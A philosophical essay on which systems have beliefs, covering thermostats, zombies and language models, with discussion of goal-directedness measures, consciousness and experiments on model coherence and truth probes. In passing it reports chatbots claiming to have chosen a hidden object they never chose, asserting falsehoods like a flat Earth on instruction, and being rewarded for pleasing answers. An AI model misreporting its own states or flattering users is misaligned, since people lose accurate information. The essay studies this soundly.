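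Suppose that getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. Wanting the cheese doesn't guarantee that the mouse is good at getting it, so we need predictions for every level of skill. MacDermott and colleagues use the ones that assume as little as possible apart from how well the mouse does. In this case, they say that it will go towards the cheese with probability

e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>),

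where β is a number that represents its skill. If β is zero, the mouse might as well toss a coin, and if β is very large, it almost never misses. We choose the β that predicts the mouse best, and then compare that prediction with a guess that treats all n options as equally likely:

MEG = the average of [ln(probability we gave to what it did) − ln(1/n)].

For a longer task, we add up the result for every decision. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

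If the mouse always goes to the cheese, our best prediction gives each choice a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A guess gives each choice a probability of a half, whose logarithm is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Its score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it goes to the cheese half the time, the score is 0.

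These are the same calculations as for the dots. A strip with 20% noise saves about 0.28 bits per dot, or 0.19 nats. In this sense, a mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five is as orderly as a striped strip in which one dot in five is wrong. The comparison also explains the odd fact that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 too. A strip with all its colours reversed is just as easy to describe as a perfect one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but for simplicity they don't.

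The highest possible score for a decision among n options is ln n. A lectern can do only one thing, so it scores ln 1, or zero, and MEG excludes it, as Dennett wanted. But a thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm scores ln 2, or 0.69, for each decision, the same as a perfect mouse. A chess player who always finds the one best move out of thirty would score 3.4. The thermostat does so well because MEG compares a description in terms of goals only with guessing, not with a description in terms of a sensor and a switch.

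MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a computer player that has to reach a corner of a small grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the player act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best player's score for wanting to reach that goal then fell, because success had become weaker evidence that it was trying. But its score stayed high when they considered other possible goals, because the player always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as though it wanted only those.

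Someone has to choose which goals to consider, and that choice can determine the answer. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is the old problem with the lectern, whose desires we could pick to suit its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by not counting a system's own actions among its possible goals. They say that a low score shows only a lack of evidence, because the goals considered may not include what the mouse really wants. The score also depends on circumstances. Two almost identical players that take different first steps may spend their time in different parts of the grid and receive very different scores.

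### A belief for the doorstop

MEG measures how far a system pursues a goal, but gives little information about what the system believes. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) deals with beliefs directly. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof did not quite establish this, and researchers have since built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues instead prove that we can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them sensibly.

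We start by deciding what counts as success, such as keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees. We then need a set R of combinations of the system's inner state and the state of its surroundings. Each combination must itself count as a success, and must always lead to another combination in R. If the system is in inner state x, we say it believes that its surroundings are in one of the states that R pairs with x:

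ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Suppose that R pairs a thermostat's "heating" state with rooms between 19 and 22 degrees. Whenever the heating is on, we say that the thermostat believes the room is in that range. Beliefs ascribed this way also change sensibly. When the system acts and senses something, a careful reasoner could work out from the old belief which states the surroundings might now be in. The new belief includes all of those states, because R always leads back into R. It may also include others, because the theorem allows the system to forget things.

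This method works for every successful regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one inner state, so the method gives it one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues. This contrast sharply separates systems whose supposed beliefs change with their inner state from those whose supposed beliefs don't, but it puts the thermostat on the same side as the detective. The detective is special because she is far more "intertwined" with her surroundings, and Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to measure that.

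The theorem also lets us interpret a system as having beliefs about any surroundings in which it would succeed, whether or not it is in them. Dennett's thermostat could have controlled the water level in a tank, so we may say that it has beliefs about a tank. An observer has to choose what to count as the system, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it. Virgo and colleagues argue that these choices don't make the beliefs arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible really exist in the system.

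### Threshold or scale?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts what it does to achieve them. Whether something meets each of these conditions depends on what they call a reference frame. We can draw the boundary around a man alone or include the stick he is using. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have that as its goal. A machine with a fixed response to each input adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in how it responds.

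They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to others. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

These conclusions are less damaging than they sound. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is an objective fact that the train is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Abel and colleagues' claim would be more worrying if no frame were better than any other. They call the choice arbitrary, but they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, which is roughly what Dennett recommends. Two sensible people may use frames that disagree about whether a thermostat has goals, but it doesn't follow that there is a sensible frame in which a person has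 none.

One definition does give a yes-or-no answer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes it from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who in 2023 described agents as systems that would change how they act if they knew their actions affected the world differently. If the mouse began to get a shock whenever it went towards the cheese, it would soon stop going. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. So the mouse is an agent and the thermostat isn't, for much the same reason Dretske would have given.

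But if we count the engineer who makes the thermostats as part of the system, the system would adapt, because she would change the wiring. Kenton and colleagues accept this sort of relativity, and Abel and colleagues quote them as saying that whether we find an agent depends on which variables we include. We also have to decide how much change is enough before we can answer yes or no. One mouse may learn after a single shock, another after fifty, and a third may only hesitate a little longer before it goes for the cheese.

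So nobody has yet measured a sharp line between real and as-if belief. MEG has a true zero, but the thermostat scores well above it. *Agents and Devices* has a natural threshold, the point where describing a system by its goals becomes the shorter description, but that threshold moves if we consider different devices or weight computing time differently. Both measures depend only on behaviour, so they would give Block's lookup table the same score as Aunt Bertha.

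## The zombie: must a believer be conscious?

A zombie, in philosophy, is a being just like a person except that it has no experience. If it burns its hand, it swears and holds the hand under the cold tap, but it feels no pain. The strictest version is a physical copy of a person, which David Chalmers used in 1996 to argue that experience is not physical. A milder version matches us only in behaviour and in how its thinking is organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people who think the mind is physical accept that this milder zombie might lack experience, so we can ask what it believes without agreeing with Chalmers.

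The zombie does well on the tests so far. It works out its replies as we do, unlike Block's table, and it learns from its mistakes. Nobody controls it by radio. We can give it parents and an evolutionary history, which Swampman lacked. When it goes to the fridge for milk, we can predict what it would do if the bottle were empty, just as we could for a conscious person. So if it doesn't believe there is milk in the fridge, that can only be because it isn't conscious.

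### Searle's connection principle

Searle had said that people have original intentionality and computers don't, and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he tied this difference to consciousness. He accepted that a man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but only in the sense that the man's brain could produce the conscious thought. Searle's connection principle is that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. A zombie's states could never become conscious, so on this principle a zombie has no beliefs.

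Searle's argument starts from what he calls aspectual shape. We always think of a thing in one way rather than another, so a man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H<sub>2</sub>O. Both desires would lead him to the same glass. Searle thinks that only the man's conscious thinking, and no fact about his behaviour or neurons, can settle which desire he has. He concludes that an unconscious desire can be for water rather than H<sub>2</sub>O only because it could give rise to a conscious one.

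Kriegel finds two claims in Searle's writing. The first is that a being can have intentional states only if it is capable of conscious ones. The second is that each unconscious intentional state must itself be potentially conscious. The first claim is enough to imply that zombies have no beliefs. The second also rules out much of what cognitive scientists talk about, such as rules of grammar that no speaker can bring to mind. Someone could reject the second claim and still deny that zombies have beliefs.

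Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind. They also doubt that "potentially conscious" has any reading that makes the principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science. If a state is potentially conscious whenever some imaginable change to the brain would make it conscious, the rules of grammar may qualify after all. If the state must be able to become conscious in the brain as it is, a man who has lost access to a memory after a stroke no longer has the belief, even if it still affects where he looks for his keys.

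Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that the principle can't explain how unconscious beliefs cause anything. Suppose a woman walks to the fridge for milk while arguing about politics and never thinks about the milk. We explain her walk by her belief that there is milk there, and the explanation depends on the belief representing it as milk. If aspectual shape exists only in consciousness, her belief has none while she walks. Her neurons move her legs, but the content of her belief seems to play no part in causing the walk. This is a serious problem for Searle, who wants to say that there are unconscious beliefs, not just neurons that could produce conscious ones.

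### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Other philosophers argue that mental states get their aboutness from consciousness. Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask us to imagine a being whose experience has always been exactly like ours, though it may be only a brain in a vat. If a picture seems crooked to us, one seems crooked to this duplicate too, and each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone is enough to make a state about something, and they call this kind of aboutness phenomenal intentionality.

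That conclusion leaves open whether a zombie could have beliefs, because experience could be one way for a state to be about something without being the only way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) makes the same point about the argument. To rule out zombie belief, one must show that there is no other way, and the usual argument is that behaviour and brain states never determine exactly what a thought is about.

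The best-known example is W. V. Quine's. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of attached rabbit parts. Anyone who points at one also points at the other, so it is hard to say what in his behaviour could show that he means rabbits. Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical example, an operation called "quus" that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a zombie has never added a number as large as 57, all its sums so far fit both operations. It may be disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, but it is also disposed to make mistakes, so we can't simply infer what it means from what it would say.

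But we seem to know that we are thinking about rabbits. Horgan and Tienson say that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it would be like to think the corresponding thought about collections of rabbit parts. If they are right, our experience determines which content our thoughts have, even though our behaviour is compatible with several. The zombie has the behaviour without the experience, so its thoughts would not be definitely about anything.

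The argument works only if thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the words and images that go with it. Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Horgan and Tienson add the case of someone in a workshop who reaches for a tool in a cabinet while talking philosophy, without putting the thought of where it is into words. Sceptics answer that understanding a sentence also brings images and feelings, which could explain the difference between the two listeners. Robert Wilson tested the claim on himself. He thought that George Bush was President and had images of a speech on CNN, then wandered about, thought the same thing again, and noticed nothing distinctive.

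Even if thinking has its own feel, it is unclear how that feel could settle what we mean by "plus", since plus and quus differ only on sums we have never thought about. Kripke considered this answer and rejected it, because no sensation determines what we should say about 68 and 57. The argument also implies that experience is something over and above the physical facts, since it holds that experience makes our thoughts perfectly definite and that all the physical facts together do not. A physicalist can more easily say, as Dennett did about "glug", that our thoughts are somewhat less definite than they seem to us, in which case the zombie's thoughts would be no less definite than ours.

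### The beliefs nobody is thinking about

Most of what a person believes is not in her experience at any given moment. She believes that grass is green even when she isn't thinking about it. Philosophers who trace all aboutness to experience must account for these standing beliefs, and Strawson denies that they are about anything. Kriegel (2013) writes that Strawson sometimes seems committed to the view that phenomenal intentionality is the only kind. On that view, the sleeping man's belief about Denver isn't about Denver, and the zombie is in the same position as someone in a dreamless sleep.

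That is hard to accept, because most of the beliefs we cite to explain what people do are standing beliefs, such as the swerving driver's belief that the road to one side was firm. We would explain a zombie driver's swerve in the same way. If the first driver's belief is real even though he never experiences it, lack of experience alone can't make the zombie's belief unreal.

Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can say that the driver's belief is connected to experience and the zombie's isn't. The driver could think consciously about the road later, or his belief may get its content from the conscious perceptions that produced it. But this connection doesn't help explain the swerve. It matters only if it determines what the belief is about, which is the issue raised by the rabbit example.

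Kriegel's own account of unconscious states is more permissive. He holds that they have whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to them, and that the experience they depend on is the interpreter's. This is close to Dennett's theory, except that the interpreter must be conscious. It appears to allow a zombie to have beliefs about milk if such an interpreter would ascribe them, although their content would be derived.

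Dennett refuses to discuss what zombies believe, because he doesn't think anyone has imagined one. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, he compares removing someone's consciousness but keeping all her mental abilities to removing her health but keeping all her bodily functions and powers. He thinks people believe they can imagine a zombie because they leave out most of those abilities. If they remembered that the zombie dreads the dentist, is distracted by toothache and is relieved when it stops, they would see that nothing was missing. A handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society quotes him demanding an argument for taking zombies seriously and adding that "tradition doesn't cut it".

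The comparison with health assumes what his opponents deny, since they think pain is more than the sum of what it makes us do. But the zombie is a problem for them too, because it sincerely insists that it is conscious, and its brain produces that claim in the same way ours do. One answer in the handout is that the zombie doesn't share our beliefs, because experience is part of what some of them are about. This is plausible for the belief that this is what a toothache feels like, but much less so for the belief that there is milk in the fridge, which isn't about experience. One could therefore take the moderate view that a being without experience would lack some of our beliefs and have the others. This would be the natural view for anyone who finds zombies conceivable but isn't persuaded by the rabbits.

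### Is anyone half conscious?

Even if belief requires consciousness, that gives us a sharp line between systems that believe and systems that don't only if consciousness itself has a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that it probably doesn't. He considers four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary between conscious things and the rest, or some things are in between, so that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they have experience. Few people will accept either of the first two. A sharp boundary would have to fall somewhere among animals that differ only slightly from their neighbours, and Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone with an ordinary scientific view of consciousness should reject that too.

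He makes a similar case about machines in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*. On one leading theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" that makes it available to the whole system. An engineer could build a system whose workspace lets information in only partly, or shares it with only half of the other parts. Almost every property that depends on a complicated mechanism has doubtful cases, and he sees no reason for consciousness to be an exception.

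The main objection to borderline consciousness is that we can't imagine a case of it. If we try to imagine being barely conscious, perhaps while waking from an anaesthetic, we imagine a faint and muddled experience, which is still an experience. In *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel replies that we would fail whether or not borderline cases exist, because imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience. This seems right, so our failure doesn't prove that there are no borderline cases. But the reply doesn't explain what it would be for experience to be half present. The usual comparison with baldness is less helpful here, because we can look at a half-bald man but can't observe or imagine a half-present experience in a similar way.

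The philosopher Michael Tye once thought that consciousness was vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), but later changed his mind. Because he also found it incredible that experience had appeared suddenly in evolution, Tye proposed that the smallest particles already contain a basic ingredient of it. This ingredient has no borderline cases, but it can't separate believers from everything else, since thermostats are made of particles too. Anyone who wants consciousness to draw a sharp line around believers must instead accept that there was a first conscious animal, which is about as hard to believe in as the Prime Mammal.

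Schwitzgebel has also argued that belief has borderline cases of its own, which he calls in-between believing. One of his examples is a man who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and would say so at once if asked, but drives towards it the next morning out of habit. Another is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist that such people either believe the thing or don't. In his view, believing something means having most of the dispositions typical of that belief, and these people have only some of them.

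The set includes dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised on finding the fridge empty. A zombie has all of these except the dispositions to have experiences. So on this account it is a borderline believer, and consciousness counts towards belief but isn't required for it. How much it counts depends on how important the feelings are in the typical case, and for a belief about milk they don't seem very important.

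### Robots, corporations and lobsters

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would naturally say, and psychologists have tested what people do say. Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* describes a study in which Bryce Huebner told people about a robot that acted exactly like a human. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted.

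In experiments published in 2010, Huebner varied a figure's body separately from what controlled it. Each subject read about one of four figures, which looked like either a human or a robot and had either a human brain or a computer inside. The experiment on pain had 95 subjects. Their answers about whether the figure believed that 2 + 2 = 4 did not differ significantly between the four figures, but their answers about pain did, with the ordinary human scoring higher than each of the others. Asked about the human-looking figure with a computer inside, 11 people agreed that it felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot with a human brain, the numbers were 9, 7 and 7. So people were fairly sure that these figures had beliefs but were divided about whether they could feel pain.

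The same pattern appears with companies. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, reviewed in Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, people rated sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, and "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored 2.8. But Adam Arico pointed out that the first sentence also includes what the regret is about. When he varied this separately, mentioning what a company was upset about made a large difference, and the word "feeling" made none. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training agreed that a simple robot saw red, with an average of 5.15 out of 7, but denied that it felt pain, at 2.54. People with such training gave seeing red 3.48. Ordinary people may not group seeing and hurting together as "experience" as philosophers do, although critics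 reply that "seeing red" can also simply mean telling red from other colours.

Surveys of what people think can't settle whether a robot believes anything, but these studies do count against the claim that our ordinary concept of belief plainly requires consciousness. If it did, Huebner's subjects should have been as hesitant to attribute arithmetical beliefs to the robot as to attribute pain to it. Huebner's subjects might have been speaking loosely, but when Arico and his colleagues asked people whether various sentences were figuratively or literally true, people tended to say it was literally true that some corporations want tax cuts.

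Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins varied how they described the mental life of an animal such as a lobster and asked people how much harming it mattered. Describing it as able to feel raised people's concern more than describing it as intelligent. In two further studies, the researchers varied how much people cared about a creature and found that those who cared more credited it with more of a mind, especially more feeling. We should therefore be careful about treating our sense that something can feel as independent evidence that it matters. Theriault and Young (2014) conclude that the intentional stance alone cannot explain our moral concern for others, and that we also take a second stance, in which we attribute emotional experience to them.

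### What the line is for

If moral status depends on feeling, the question of which systems have beliefs is much less urgent. Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), calls sentience, by which he means the ability to suffer or enjoy things, "the only defensible boundary of concern". On this view, a newborn baby matters even though it has few beliefs, and a chess program doesn't, however many beliefs we ascribe to it.

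Singer also holds that a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests (Phelan and Waytz, *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*, 2012). Several philosophers now dispute this. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that an agent with its own aims and preferences counts morally even if it feels nothing. François Kammerer's *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) questions whether experience has the special moral importance that most people give it. *AI Wellbeing* defends the possibility that an artificial system could be better or worse off without being conscious, because its desires could be satisfied or frustrated.

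Their best argument comes from human life. If a man wants his wife to be faithful and she deceives him until he dies, many people think his life went worse because the world was not as he wanted it to be, even though he never felt the difference. If an unfelt frustration can harm him, it isn't obvious why it couldn't harm a zombie that wanted the same thing. Singer's side can answer that the man's desire matters because he cared, and that caring consists partly in how he would have felt if he had known. The zombie would have shouted and wept if it had found out, but on their view there would have been nobody for the deception to matter to.

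Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. Sytsma and Machery found that people give independent weight to experience and agency. But those who think desire is enough need to care more than Dennett did about where real desire begins. If the thermostat really wants the room to be at 20 degrees, even a little, on their view it has a small interest in our closing the window. They must either accept this or find a principled reason to say that it wants nothing.

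## The language model: does it believe what it says?

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that takes in some text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two phases of training. Engineers first feed the network the beginnings of a great many passages from the internet, and after each prediction they adjust its numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After this phase, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Engineers then have people rate the model's answers to various requests, and adjust the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely. The resulting model usually answers as a helpful assistant.

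People have to infer a dog's beliefs from what it does, but they can ask a language model what it believes. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit, the model, unlike Brandom's parrot, will answer, give reasons, accept what follows from its answer and sometimes retract it. But its claims are much less stable than a person's. A single instruction at the start of a conversation can make it claim repeatedly that the Earth is flat, while the same network tells another user that the Earth is round.

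A large language model can't be a lookup table, though some critics call it one, because it has no room to store a separate reply to every text that somebody might type. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows 128,000<sup>3</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, texts of just three tokens, which is roughly 30,000 for every adjustable number in the network. The model has memorized some texts, but it has to compute most of its replies. Block's objection to lookup tables therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that it believes anything.

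### Do "knows" and "believes" mislead?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these models seem more human than they are. He argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict the next item in a sequence.

Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses what engineers trained a system to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to track the truth about many things, at least partly because it helped. Keeping track of which sentences are true might likewise help a model predict text, just as looking ahead helps Leela propose good moves. The objection is sound, but it shows only that a model could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out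 to have none.

Shanahan later found a use for the words he had warned against. In 2023, he and two colleagues proposed that we treat a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character believes something without saying that the network does. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that it has thought of an object, and the user has twenty questions to guess what it is. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user makes it produce that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well, so it apparently never had one in mind. Its statement that it had thought of something was part of the role. (A newer model that writes private notes before replying could choose an object there and stick to it.)

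The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this caution is misplaced. They take it literally that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that anything that answers questions well knows things, and therefore believes them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers a similar argument, about a model that can name the capital of France, and finds it too simple. A mind can represent something without believing it. A man who imagines that his house is on fire hasn't made a mistake just because the house is fine, but if he believes it's on fire, his belief has failed to do what beliefs are supposed to do.

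Whether a language model has beliefs depends partly on what its states are supposed to do. In the first phase of training, the correct continuation of a flat-earther's pamphlet is often false, so a state that helps the network produce it hasn't failed. In the second phase, people mostly reward true answers, though they also reward pleasing ones. The case for beliefs is therefore better for the assistant than for the network before the second phase.

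Cappelen and Dever also point out that people soon lose the impression of talking to somebody when they use ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' sentences into questions, whereas with a current model the impression lasts. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent model might only strengthen the illusion. They accept "as-if" descriptions of a model's goals, memory and inferences, but regard real intentionality as a separate question. They are right that an impression proves little. But if consistent behaviour doesn't count as evidence of belief, they need to say what would, and they turn to how models work inside.

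Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no evidence about a model's behaviour could settle the matter. He follows Brandom in holding that a speaker must occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge him, sanction him and stop taking his word for things. In a conversation between a person and a model, only the person occupies such a position, however capable the model is. A user can challenge a model, and it often withdraws what it said, but Fenoglio holds that it is the user who makes this count as a withdrawal. His argument has more force against calling the model a speaker than against ascribing beliefs to it. We need to mention where a dog thinks the cat is to explain what the dog does, even though nobody holds dogs to their word. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position. If they did, a model could become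 a real speaker without any change inside it, much as the coin detector's states came to mean something different in Panama.

Others are more willing to apply mental words to models. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, points out that we say a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals once did. He thinks mental words mislead when they suggest abilities a model lacks, but that avoiding them is also misleading if it suggests the model can't do things it can. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly finds no decisive argument against ascribing beliefs to models, though it recommends more caution about consciousness. This advice is sensible, but it settles whether models believe anything only if belief consists in having certain abilities, which Searle would deny.

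Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behavior well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) asks whether a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does. One difficulty for that idea is that a model can make up a name for something new and then use the name to refer to it. Beliefs and intentions would easily explain this, so the paper concludes that anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true should become more confident that models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents, programs that combine a model with a memory and goals, have beliefs on every viable theory that defines belief by interpretation or by dispositions to act.

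### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to describe models without settling this dispute. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Suppose a model repairing a program rewrites line 40, then runs the program again to see whether the error has gone. The model quasi-believes that the error was in line 40, whether or not it really believes this.

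Interpretivists define belief itself this way. They also claim that our best judgements of what somebody believes match the truth, which Byrne calls a bold conjecture in *Interpretivism*. On this view, an ideal interpreter could find out everything a person believes, and no further fact could prove the interpreter wrong. Chalmers adopts the definition but not the conjecture, and he thinks most philosophers reject the conjecture.

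A belief can be both real and a quasi-belief. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge also quasi-believes it, because we can interpret her behaviour as expressing that belief. Everything Dennett would call a believer has quasi-beliefs, but the term leaves open whether some of these things fall short of real belief.

Dennett came close to Chalmers's idea of quasi-belief in 1971, when he was happy to call the ascribed states "Intentional whatnots". By the time of *True Believers*, he would have found the prefix "quasi-" pointless. It suggests that a system might be thoroughly predictable as a rational agent and still lack something that real belief requires, which he had come to deny. Chalmers's proposal differs from Dennett's later view because it allows for this distinction, without saying where the line falls or whether there is one. Searle and Dennett could therefore both agree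 that a chatbot quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that they are too easy to have to be useful. It argues that ELIZA would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users, and that Chalmers's argument would be much the same whether it was about ELIZA or a modern model. This objection seems unfair to Chalmers's definition, which requires an appropriate scheme of interpretation. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* requires a good explanation to be considerably simpler than the alternatives and to predict what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances. If we hold ascriptions of belief to that standard, ELIZA fails, because its short list of rules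 predicts its behavior better than ascribing beliefs to it does.

The same critic's more serious objection is that a user can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. If a single prompt can do that, "quasi-belief" seems to describe a prediction about one context more than a state of mind.

Chalmers can reply that he assigns the quasi-beliefs to the thread, the chain of computations in which each step receives the conversation so far as its memory. The thread is distinct from the model and the machine, since a company runs the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. The thread with the flat-Earth claims and the thread with the astronomy lessons are then two quasi-believers, and neither holds both views. But this doesn't help when a user changes the model's role halfway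 through a conversation.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Researchers can test whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They asked sixteen separate questions about every case, three requesting a probability in different ways and thirteen requesting a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient for the disease.

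They supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers and represented how strongly the model believed that the patient was ill. The odds that it would say yes to a particular decision then depend on z:

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β ln [z / (1 − z)].

They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, α and β determine how strong the belief has to be for yes to be more likely than no. Some restriction like this is necessary because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour, just as a complicated enough key could translate a scattering of confetti into a game of chess.

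Smolin and Wilder estimated a single hidden number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers made no detectable difference to the predictions. In the best models, the answer to a single question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable.

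Some of the decisions presented the same problem in different words. If failing to test a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, it makes sense to order the test whenever the probability of disease is above one in three. The same threshold applies to accepting a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if he isn't. The strongest model switched from no to yes near the right probability in every version, but weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability.

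This directly tests the kind of prediction on which Dennett based his theory, and the best models do well, at least on isolated questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. But the sceptic can no longer say that the models' answers are too incoherent for talk of belief to be useful. The weaker models' decisions also varied with z, but less reliably, which suggests that belief of this sort comes in degrees.

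The experiment also bears on Chalmers's claim about threads. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models begin reasoning about a case in five separate conversations, then asked for several probabilities in each. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had started. Answers from one conversation still helped to predict those from another, though usually less well than answers from the same conversation did. Much of what a model quasi-believes therefore comes from its training and is the same in every thread, but a thread can also form quasi-beliefs of its own.

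### Looking inside

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour could reveal what a model believes. Paying a person for accurate forecasts can reveal what she really expects, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers do have complete access to the numbers inside a model, however, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking there for a mark that distinguishes sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false, and that helps determine what it says.

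The usual tool is a probe, like those that researchers used to find future moves in Leela. While the model reads a statement, the researcher records a list h of its internal numbers, and the probe then calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>),

where w gives a weight to each number in the list and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b so that true statements get high scores and false ones low scores, then tries the probe on new statements.

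Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early probing methods of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, and found that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways, though they had seemed to work well. A probe that had learned to recognise true statements could fail on statements with "not" added. If it labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, it is detecting something other than what the model believes.

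Their later paper sets four standards for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model has learned about, because otherwise we have no reason to connect it with truth. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its denial don't both come out as probable. It should be uniform, meaning that the same representation serves for geography, medicine and everything else. And the model must use it, so that changing the representation changes the model's answers. Kenneth Li and colleagues showed something like this in 2023, when they shifted a model's internal numbers in the direction a probe had identified and its answers became more truthful. Each standard is a matter of degree, so even these tests of inner structure don't draw a sharp line.

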